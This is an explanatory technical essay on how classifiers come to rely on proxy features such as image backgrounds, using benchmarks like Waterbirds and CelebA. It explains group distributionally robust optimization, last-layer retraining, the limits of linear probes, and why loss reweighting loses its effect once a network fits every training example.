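# What group reweighting and last-layer retraining reveal about unused core features

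## Core features, proxies and the last layer of a network

A classifier is a program trained on correctly labeled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs, into classes. It can get the labels right for reasons its designers didn't intend. Suppose a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds in the training photographs appear in front of water. The water then predicts the label almost as well as the bird does, so a classifier that relies on the water will do well on most of these photographs but mislabel a duck in a forest. The core feature is the property the designers want the model to use, such as the shape of the bird. A proxy is a property that goes with the label in training but is not what the label means, such as the background. Much of the literature calls this a "spurious feature".

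Researchers have several remedies. Group distributionally robust optimization trains the model to reduce its loss on the group of examples where that loss is highest. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the network's last layer. This often works, which suggests that the network's internal features already represented the bird's shape and the last layer gave them too little weight, though it is less clear how far the evidence supports this reading.

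*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The definition also requires that quick tuning could get the system to do the intended task, so it matters whether the system already has the intended feature. If the feature is present with too little weight, a small correction may be enough, whereas a system that lacks the feature has to learn something new.

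### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the now-standard test case in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs from a collection of bird species and pasted each one onto a water scene (ocean or lake) or a land scene (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from a second collection. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, albatrosses and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

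Label and background together divide the images into four groups, a group being all the examples that share one combination of label and proxy value. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the number of training images in each:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 (73.0%) | 184 (3.8%) |
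| Waterbird | 56 (1.2%) | 1,057 (22.0%) |

The background agrees with the label in 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95.0%. The other 240 images make up the minority groups, in which the proxy points to the wrong label. Two widely read papers, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), print the same four counts with the bird classes the wrong way round. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, give the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land, which matches the table above but not the two papers.

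Average accuracy over all images hides errors in the minority groups. A classifier that used only the background would label 95.0% of the training images correctly but get all 240 minority images wrong. One that misclassified every waterbird on land and nothing else would score 98.8%.

Real networks do somewhat better than that on the rare images. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a widely used image network pretrained on other photographs, and trained it until it labelled every Waterbirds training image correctly. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. In a test set with the training proportions, only about one image in 86 would show a waterbird on land, too few to measure accuracy reliably. They therefore gave the test set equal numbers of land and water backgrounds within each class (2,225 of each for landbirds, 642 of each for waterbirds),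 and weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set to compute the average. A group with a 1.2% share and a 40% error rate lowers that average by less than half a point.

### Standard training and worst-group accuracy

Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the network parameters that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss of one example is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right label. With n training examples, the quantity to minimize is

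(1/n) · Σᵢ loss(model(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its label. Sorting the examples by group turns the same quantity into a weighted sum, in which p_g is the share of group g in the training set and L_g is its average loss:

Σ_g p_g · L_g

For Waterbirds, the four shares are 0.730, 0.220, 0.038 and 0.012, so a reduction in the loss on landbirds on land counts 62 times as much as an equal reduction on waterbirds on land.

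Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy of a model on the group where it does worst. A model that relies on the core feature should do about equally well in every group, so a wide gap between average and worst-group accuracy is the usual sign that a model relies on the proxy. To measure it, someone must already know the proxy and have labeled the test images with it. A low score doesn't prove reliance on the proxy, because a small group can be hard for other reasons. In Waterbirds, for example, three species of landbird are mislabeled as "waterbird". According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), this error explains why two methods scored better on a deliberately altered version of the dataset than on the original.

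Figures for standard training also vary widely between papers. For a Waterbirds model without any remedy, Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3%, Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9%, and Idrissi and colleagues report 85.5%. Much of this variation comes from tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of training settings and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set, so their "plain" baseline had already benefited from knowledge of the groups. Kirichenko and colleagues' figure fell from 74.9% to 24.1% when they changed one setting, increasing the penalty on large weights tenfold. Whether a reported gain of 20 points is large or trivial therefore depends on the baseline.

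### Three other benchmarks

Three more datasets recur in this literature. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, labeled by whether the person is blond. The proxy is gender, since women make up 94% of the blond faces (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, 2022). MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The proxy is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, since these words are much more common in contradictions. CivilComments contains readers' comments on online articles, labeled "toxic" or "not toxic". The proxy is the mention of a demographic identity, such as female, Black or Muslim.

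Kirichenko and colleagues applied standard training to all four datasets. The accuracies below are theirs, and the group sizes are from LaBonte and colleagues.

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation | 82.8% | 65.9% |
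| CivilComments | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments without an identity | 92.1% | 55.6% |

The group size and the 55.6% in the CivilComments row follow different conventions. The group size comes from a simplified version with four groups, which records only whether a comment mentions any of eight identities. The 55.6% follows the convention of *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes the dataset. *WILDS* treats each identity separately, lets the groups overlap and takes the lowest result.

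The proxies differ widely in strength. In Waterbirds, the background almost determines the label, since 98% of the birds on land are landbirds and 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds. Gender is a weaker proxy in CelebA, where 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. The best guess from gender alone is always "not blond", so gender can do harm only by biasing a prediction that also depends on the hair. The proxy is weaker still in CivilComments, where 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. Because the Waterbirds proxy is unusually strong, findings from that dataset may not carry over to datasets with weaker proxies.

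Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the methods that did best on one benchmark did poorly on another, and concluded that some benchmarks do not meaningfully measure a method's performance. Researchers still use the same datasets. For example, the experiments in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) include Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

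### The representation and the last layer

The networks in these experiments work in two stages, which Izmailov and colleagues write as m = h ∘ e. First, the feature extractor e, a long stack of layers, turns the input into a list of numbers called the representation, which has 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50. Then the head h, usually a single linear layer, turns the representation into class scores. This is the last layer of the network. It computes each score by multiplying each number in the representation by a weight and adding up the products, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single score is enough, positive for one class and negative for the other.

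The last layer can only weight features that the representation contains. When a model misclassifies waterbirds in a forest, the representation may contain too little information about the bird, or it may contain enough, but the last layer gives more weight to the trees. LaBonte and colleagues describe this overweighting as the key hypothesis behind deep feature reweighting and call for further investigation of it.

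We need two more terms to test the hypothesis. A feature is linearly decodable if a linear classifier can recover it from the network's representation. To test this, researchers freeze the network, record its representations of many inputs, and train a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the feature from them. A feature is used if changing it while holding everything else fixed changes the model's output. A feature can be decodable without being used, as we can see in a very small model.

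### A two-feature example

Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the representation consist of just two numbers. The core feature c always equals y. The proxy s equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the remaining 5%. A head with weights (w₁, w₂) computes the score w₁c + w₂s and answers with its sign. Multiplying the score by y gives the margin, which is positive exactly when the answer is right:

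- where the proxy agrees with the label, the margin is w₁ + w₂;
- where it disagrees, the margin is w₁ − w₂.

With weights (1, 2), the margin is 3 on the majority and −1 on the minority, so the model is right in 95% of all cases but in none of the minority cases, even though the representation contains c, which predicts the label perfectly. Changing the weights to (1, 0) leaves both features unchanged but makes the margin 1 everywhere, so the model is always right. Weights of (2, 1) also make it always right, with margins of 3 and 1, so the repair doesn't have to remove the proxy completely. As long as neither weight is negative, the model is always right if the core feature has the larger weight, and not otherwise. The example assumes the weights (1, 2). Why training would settle on anything like them, when c alone is enough, depends on what happens once a model fits every training example.

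The example reduces 2,048 numbers to two, but networks trained on Waterbirds also seem to add separate contributions from the bird and the background. Kirichenko and colleagues gave a trained network each test image in three forms: complete, with only the bird, and with only the background. The score for the complete image was close to the sum of the scores for its two parts.

They also tested what happens without the proxy. In the example, setting s to 0 gives the head with weights (1, 2) a margin of 1 on every case, so a model that failed the whole minority now gets everything right. The real networks behaved much like this. A network trained on the usual 95% mixture had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey, with no change to its last layer. That is close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start.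 Every grey picture had the same background, so only the bird can have separated the classes. The last layer must therefore have given the bird some weight already, but it gave the background enough to override the bird in many of the conflicting images. The test doesn't establish how much of the network's ability to recognise the birds came from training on Waterbirds, because it started with weights from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

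### Absent, weak, decodable or used

When a model fails on its minority groups, the core feature may be absent from the representation, weakly represented, linearly decodable but little used, or already used. Small changes to the two-feature example show how much a new last layer can help in each case.

If the core feature is absent, the representation holds only s, so waterbirds on land and landbirds on land produce the same number. A head therefore loses as much accuracy on one group as it gains on the other, and no choice of weights can raise worst-group accuracy above 50%.

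A core feature is weakly represented when it reaches the last layer with added noise. Suppose the representation holds c plus a normally distributed error. A head that uses only this number is right in 84% of cases when the error has a standard deviation of 1, and in 69% when the standard deviation is 2. New last-layer weights can raise the worst group's accuracy to that level, but raising it further requires a better feature extractor.

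The feature c is linearly decodable but little used under the weights (1, 2), and it is used under (2, 1) or (1, 0). The difference is one of degree. Under (1, 2), flipping c moves the score by 2 and flipping s moves it by 4, so c affects the score but never changes the predicted class. Under (0, 2), flipping c has no effect, yet a probe would recover c perfectly.

A probe cannot distinguish these heads, because it takes only the representation as input, and the heads all share the same one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that high probe accuracy means a property can be decoded from a network's internal activity, which may include leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this on a language model's true-or-false answers. The features that a probe weighted most heavily overlapped only weakly with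 those that the model's output was sensitive to. Deleting features important to both the probe and the model flipped the model's answers substantially more than deleting an equal number important only to the probe.

Linear probes can also miss features that are present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a failed linear probe does not show that a feature is absent, since the information may be in a form that no linear classifier can read. For example, suppose the representation holds s and the product c·s instead of s and c. Multiplying the two numbers gives c exactly, but no weighted sum of them separates waterbirds from landbirds, so retraining only the last layer cannot recover c.

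A probe fitted to the Waterbirds training set could reach 95% accuracy by decoding the background, which is only a proxy for the type of bird. This is why Kirichenko and colleagues and Izmailov and colleagues both fit their probes to data in which all groups are the same size. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) draws a related distinction for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. A feature is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on inputs like those the probe was fitted to, and strongly decodable if the same probe, without refitting, still works on inputs that the experimenter has altered.

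Only an intervention can show that a network uses a feature. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted by ordinary least squares decoded their target from a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. But the directions they found failed when tested by intervention, even when the probes were trained on every possible input. Waterbirds allows intervention on the input itself, because each image combines separate pictures of a bird and a background. If the same bird is pasted onto a different background, any change in the score comes from the background.

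## Group distributionally robust optimization

Standard training minimizes an average, in which the 56 waterbirds on land count for very little. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes a maximum instead. With L_g again for the average loss on group g, and θ for the network's parameters, the objective is

minimize over θ the maximum max_g L_g(θ)

Under group DRO, a change to the network counts as an improvement only if it lowers the worst group's loss, no matter how many examples the other groups contain.

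The name comes from a wider family of methods that minimize the loss under the worst of a set of possible test distributions. The set often contains every distribution within some distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues note that this can mean training a model for implausible cases. Group DRO limits the set to mixtures of the known groups, in any proportions. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group, which gives the maximum above. Others had already used this objective for shifts in label frequencies and data sources. Sagawa and colleagues studied it in networks large enough to fit every training example and developed a more stable training algorithm for it.

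### The training algorithm

An earlier algorithm picked out the group with the highest average loss at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Theirs keeps a weight q_g for each group and shifts the weights gradually. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the problem becomes

minimize over θ the maximum over q of Σ_g q_g · L_g(θ)

This has the same solution as before, since the maximum over q puts all the weight on the worst group. Each step of training has four parts:

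1. Pick a group g at random, with equal probability for every group, and pick a training example from it.
2. Compute the network's loss ℓ on that example and multiply q_g by exp(η_q · ℓ), where η_q is a constant that sets how fast the weights move.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the parameters from θ to θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so this step lowers the loss, and it is longer when the group has more weight. The constant η_θ is the learning rate.

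Here are three updates on Waterbirds with invented losses and η_q = 0.5. Idrissi and colleagues used 0.1, which moves the weights more slowly.

| Sampled example | Loss | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.0 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.475 | 0.175 |
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.173 | 0.471 | 0.173 |
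| Waterbird on land | 1.5 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.114 |

In the first update, the weight for waterbirds on land grows by a factor of exp(0.5 × 2.0) = 2.718, from 0.25 to 0.680. Dividing the four weights by their sum, 1.430, gives 0.475 for waterbirds on land and 0.175 for each of the other groups. The network then takes a gradient step multiplied by 0.475. The landbird in the second update has a small loss, so the weights hardly change, and the gradient step is multiplied by only 0.182. By the third update, the network has improved a little on waterbirds on land, but their loss is still high, so their weight rises to 0.653.

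The weights depend on accumulated losses, not just the latest one. After three updates, waterbirds on land have a total loss of 3.5 and landbirds on land have 0.1. The ratio of their weights is exp(0.5 × 3.4), or about 5.5. A group with high past losses therefore keeps a high weight until the other groups accumulate losses of their own. When all the losses are close to zero, step 2 multiplies each weight by about 1, so the weights barely change.

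In practice, Sagawa and colleagues process examples in batches, and training takes less than 5% longer than standard training. They proved that the expected error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters. The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so the evidence in that case is experimental.

### Ordinary and strong regularization

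A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so its average loss and worst-group loss are both already close to optimal. Group DRO then has little left to improve, even if the network does badly on new images from the smallest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with stronger regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data.

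They tried two forms of regularization. An L2 penalty adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters, which penalizes large parameters. The usual value of λ for a ResNet-50 is 0.0001, and they raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Early stopping ends training before the network fits all the training data. They stopped after one pass through the data on the image datasets, instead of 300 passes for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA. On MultiNLI, where the network was BERT, a language model, they stopped after 3 passes instead of 20.

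In the table, each cell gives the accuracy of standard training first and that of group DRO second, in percent.

| Regularization | Dataset | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Waterbirds | 97.3 / 97.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 60.0 / 76.9 |
| Ordinary | CelebA | 94.8 / 94.7 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 41.1 / 41.1 |
| Ordinary | MultiNLI | 82.5 / 82.0 | 99.9 / 99.0 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
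| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 / 96.6 | 35.7 / 97.5 | 21.3 / 84.6 |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 95.8 / 93.5 | 40.4 / 93.4 | 37.8 / 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 / 93.2 | 7.1 / 74.2 | 6.7 / 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 / 91.8 | 14.2 / 85.1 | 25.0 / 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 / 81.4 | 78.6 / 83.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

With ordinary regularization, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it brought no improvement in this setting, but judging by the Waterbirds result, group DRO can have some effect even on a network that fits all its training data.

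On the image datasets, stronger regularization lowered worst-group accuracy with standard training but raised it with group DRO. On Waterbirds, standard training's worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3% under the L2 penalty and to 6.7% under early stopping, while group DRO's rose from 76.9% to 84.6% under the L2 penalty and to 86.0% under early stopping. The training accuracies show that when a network can no longer fit every example, standard training leaves the errors in the smallest groups, where they hardly affect the average.

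The two-feature example shows the same trade-off under the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)). The squared weights of the heads (1, 1) and (√2, 0) both add up to 2, so the two heads have the same L2 penalty. The first head uses the proxy and has a margin of 2 on the majority and 0 on the minority. The second gives the proxy no weight and has a margin of 1.41 on both groups.

| Head | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss (95% / 5%) | Worst-group loss |
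|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.155 | 0.693 |
| (√2, 0) | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.218 |

Group DRO favors the head that ignores the proxy, while standard training favors the head that uses it, because the proxy increases the margin on 95% of the examples. This conflict disappears without a limit on the weights, because scaling up any head that classifies every example correctly brings all the losses arbitrarily close to zero.

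Regularized group DRO lowers average accuracy compared with standard training under ordinary regularization. With the L2 penalty, average accuracy fell by 0.7 points on Waterbirds and 1.3 on CelebA. With early stopping, it fell by 4.1 points on Waterbirds, 3.0 on CelebA and 1.1 on MultiNLI. The 3-point drop on CelebA came with a 47-point gain in accuracy on blond men.

MultiNLI has no row for the L2 penalty because penalties from 0.01 to 10 gave BERT similar or lower worst-group accuracy, so the form of regularization matters as well as its strength. The L2 rows for Waterbirds and CelebA reflect both a stronger penalty and a lower learning rate, which Sagawa and colleagues cut a hundredfold on Waterbirds and tenfold on CelebA to keep training stable.

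Idrissi and colleagues' results support the main finding for group DRO. When they allowed only weak penalties and no early stopping, its worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 10.3 points across four datasets. But their standard training lost nearly as much, 9.4 points, so regularization doesn't always harm it. On CelebA, their standard training reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy with a penalty of 0.1, while Sagawa and colleagues measured 37.8% with the same penalty. Idrissi and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher and chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on labeled validation data. The harm from regularization in standard training therefore depends heavily on the other settings.

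### An adjustment for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups did worse on new images than on training images. In the Waterbirds model with the L2 penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. The group with the highest training loss may therefore not be the one with the highest test loss. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term that is larger for smaller groups:

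minimize over θ the maximum over g of [ L_g(θ) + C/√n_g ]

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a constant the researcher tunes. With C = 2, which worked best on the Waterbirds validation set, the term is 2/√56 = 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 2/√3,498 = 0.03 for landbirds on land. Since the term doesn't depend on θ, it has no gradient and only changes which group counts as the worst. Training therefore keeps shifting weight to waterbirds on land until their training loss is 0.23 below that of landbirds on land. In standard training, the same term would add a constant to the average loss and have no effect on the model.

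On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gap between training and test accuracy varied less from group to group, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Setting C too high, at 4, improved performance on the small groups but worsened it on the large ones.

### Comparison with fixed weights

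A simpler remedy is to weight each group by the inverse of its frequency and keep the weights fixed. In practice, researchers often sample every group equally, so that the 56 waterbirds on land supply a quarter of the examples the network sees. Group DRO also starts with equal sampling and equal weights, but then shifts weight toward the groups with high losses.

Training with fixed weights of this kind minimizes the plain average of the group losses, which can favor a different model than minimizing the largest group loss. Suppose one model has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 on the four groups, while another has 0.4 on each. Equal weights favor the first because its average loss is 0.3 rather than 0.4, while group DRO favors the second because its largest loss is 0.4 rather than 0.9.

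Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights gives the group DRO solution, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. When the loss is non-convex, such weights may not exist. They constructed an example with two data points in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to 1.0.

The experiments show a clear advantage on only one dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent after each team had tuned both methods.

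| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling (Sagawa and colleagues) | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 | – |
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | – |
| Equal sampling (Idrissi and colleagues) | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO (Idrissi and colleagues) | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Among the methods that use group labels, Idrissi and colleagues found a statistically significant difference only on MultiNLI. They suggest this is because the proxy there is mild, since by their counts only 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word. Equal sampling removes the link between negation and label, but the network then sees much less of the variety in the large groups. Group DRO can shift the weights only as far as the losses require. On the other three datasets, discarding examples until all groups were equally small worked about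 as well as group DRO and made each pass through the data about eight times faster.

### Comparisons with later methods

Group DRO is still a standard baseline. Three recent papers each compare it with Just Train Twice (JTT), deep feature reweighting (DFR) and a new method. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* extends group DRO by also perturbing each example's representation in the direction that raises the loss. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the network without group labels, then refits the last layer on labeled validation data. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) adds a penalty that pulls together the average representations of the groups within each class. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

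| Paper | Dataset | Standard | JTT | DFR | Group DRO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* | Waterbirds | 62.6 | 83.8 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| | CelebA | 47.7 | 81.5 | 80.7 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Waterbirds | 74.9 | 86.7 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| | CelebA | 46.9 | 81.1 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
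| Deng and colleagues | Waterbirds | 79.0 | 80.8 | 91.3 | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| | CelebA | 49.1 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 88.0 | 88.5 |

The new methods beat group DRO by 0.2 to 2.6 points, which is little progress for benchmarks this old. Deng and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, but Wang and colleagues copied the older figures from earlier papers with differing set-ups, so small differences between the figures Wang and colleagues report mean little. Group DRO uses a group label for every training example, while DFR, as Wang and colleagues list it, needs group labels only for the validation set. DFR is still level with group DRO or slightly ahead on Waterbirds.

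CivilComments leaves more room for improvement. Wang and colleagues report 78.7% for their method and 70.0% for group DRO. *Change is Hard* (2023), an earlier benchmark study, reports 69.5% for group DRO, 63.2% for standard training, 68.2% for resampling and 66.5% for DFR.

Group DRO does less well with two proxies. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object correlate with the label, Deng and colleagues measured 74.1% for group DRO and 78.1% for DFR. On a version of CelebA where the label is smiling and the proxies are gender and age, group DRO reached 55.7% and DFR 73.9%. For these two datasets, they selected models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, which may have distorted the comparison.

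Results are also erratic when minority examples are very scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods on nine image datasets, eight of which had only 8 training examples in each minority group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 53.9% on one tissue dataset but lowered it from 7.3% to 4.8% on one face dataset. It beat DFR on seven of the nine datasets. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that had already finished standard training and gave DFR no fresh data, so neither method was tested under its usual conditions. The validation sets for those eight datasets held only two examples per minority group, so the choice of settings depended largely on chance.

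### What group DRO requires, and what its success leaves open

Group DRO requires someone to identify the proxy in advance and label every training example with it. Group labels on the validation data also help with model selection. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points. The Waterbirds validation set makes selection unusually easy because it has the same balanced backgrounds as the test set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training data.

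Group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy even when the group labels are imperfect. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% using standard training. But in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), some groupings gave group DRO lower worst-group accuracy than the baseline.

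Group DRO also assumes that new examples from a group resemble the training examples from that group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tests this on a version of CelebA in which the blond men wear no glasses in the training set but do in the test set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original dataset to 59.8% on this version, where the paper's extension of group DRO reached 72.1%.

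A lower loss does not always mean better answers. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applies group reweighting to models that produce structured labels. In its experiments, standard DRO reduced the average group loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but it also lowered the F1 score, which combines the precision and completeness of the predicted labels, by 2.1 points for the main codes and 1.4 for the sub-codes.

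Group DRO retrains the whole network, so a rise in worst-group accuracy may mean that the feature extractor learned the core feature better, that the last layer gave it more weight, or both. Deng and colleagues took a CelebA network that had reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy with group DRO, froze its feature extractor and trained a new last layer on the usual biased data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as the 40.0% they got with features from standard training. The features alone therefore didn't make the network robust. Replacing the original last layer may not explain the whole drop, though, as Deng and colleagues point out that differences in optimization could account for part of it.

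## Why upweighting does little once every training example is fitted

Upweighting multiplies the losses of some training examples by a constant. For example, weighting the Waterbirds groups by inverse frequency makes each waterbird on land count as much as 62 landbirds on land. A model too small to fit all its training examples must get some wrong, and the weights change which errors add least to the total loss. A network that can fit every example doesn't face this trade-off, because it can bring every loss close to zero with or without the weights. Many settings of its parameters do this, some by relying on the bird and others by relying on the background, and the weighted loss is nearly the same for all of them. The setting the network ends up with depends on the training algorithm.

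### The maximum-margin argument

The theory is clearest for linear classifiers, such as a last layer on top of fixed features. With parameters θ, the margin on example i is y_i(θ·x_i), as in the two-feature example. The data are linearly separable if some θ makes every margin positive. Scaling up that θ lowers the logistic loss on every example, so no finite θ is best. Training therefore keeps making θ longer, but the predictions depend only on its direction.

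Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent with a small enough step size, this direction tends to the maximum-margin solution, whose smallest margin is as large as possible:

maximize over θ with ‖θ‖ = 1 the minimum min_i y_i(θ·x_i)

The reason is the shape of the logistic loss. When an example's margin m is large, its contribution to the gradient is proportional to e^(−m), so an example with margin 10 contributes about 148 (e⁵) times as much as one with margin 15. These ratios increase as θ grows, until only the examples with the smallest margins (the support vectors) affect the direction of θ.

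If an example has weight k, its pull becomes k·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log k)), so the weight has the same effect as reducing the margin by log k. A weight of 62 is equivalent to reducing the margin by about 4.1. That is a large change when margins are around 5, but only 1% when they are around 400, and in the limit it has no effect on the direction. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter argument for whole-number weights. Tripling a point's weight is the same as including the point three times, and extra copies do not change the maximum-margin solution.

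The argument requires positive weights, because a weight of zero removes the example from training. It is also specific to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, another common training algorithm, has a different bias. *Position* (2026) describes an extension by Lyu and Li from linear models to homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the parameters by some factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. In Lyu and Li's experiments on small images, margins kept growing after the networks had fitted the training data.

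Convergence is extremely slow, though. In the linear case, the smallest margin is only about log t after t steps, so training would need about e⁴¹, or 6 × 10¹⁷, steps before those 4.1 units were a tenth of the smallest margin. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) makes this objection to explanations based on the limit. Weights can still matter before the limit, and *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) analyzes how they change the speed of convergence. Experiments are needed to show whether they have stopped mattering by the end of a real training run.

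### How weights lose their effect in deep networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they no longer had a clear effect. Networks with different class weights gave a test image the same label 82% of the time on average, compared with 78% for networks with the same class weights but different random starting points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 82% is based on majority votes of nine networks, which vary less than the labels from single networks.

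The effect of the weights faded only long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, while researchers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments and also found a strong early effect that later faded. Both studies weighted classes, not groups defined by a proxy.

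An L2 penalty preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. This fits the margin argument, since an L2 penalty keeps the parameters from growing and dropout does not. Batch normalization, which rescales the activity inside a network, also preserved some effect, for reasons Byrd and Lipton could not determine. They were wary of relying on the L2 penalty because a weight's effect then depends on a setting that has no obvious connection to it.

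### Weights that change during training

Group DRO changes its weights during training, so a theorem about fixed weights does not cover it. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) therefore studied every method that minimizes a weighted average of the example losses at each step, even if the weights change between steps. This class includes standard training, inverse-frequency weighting and group DRO.

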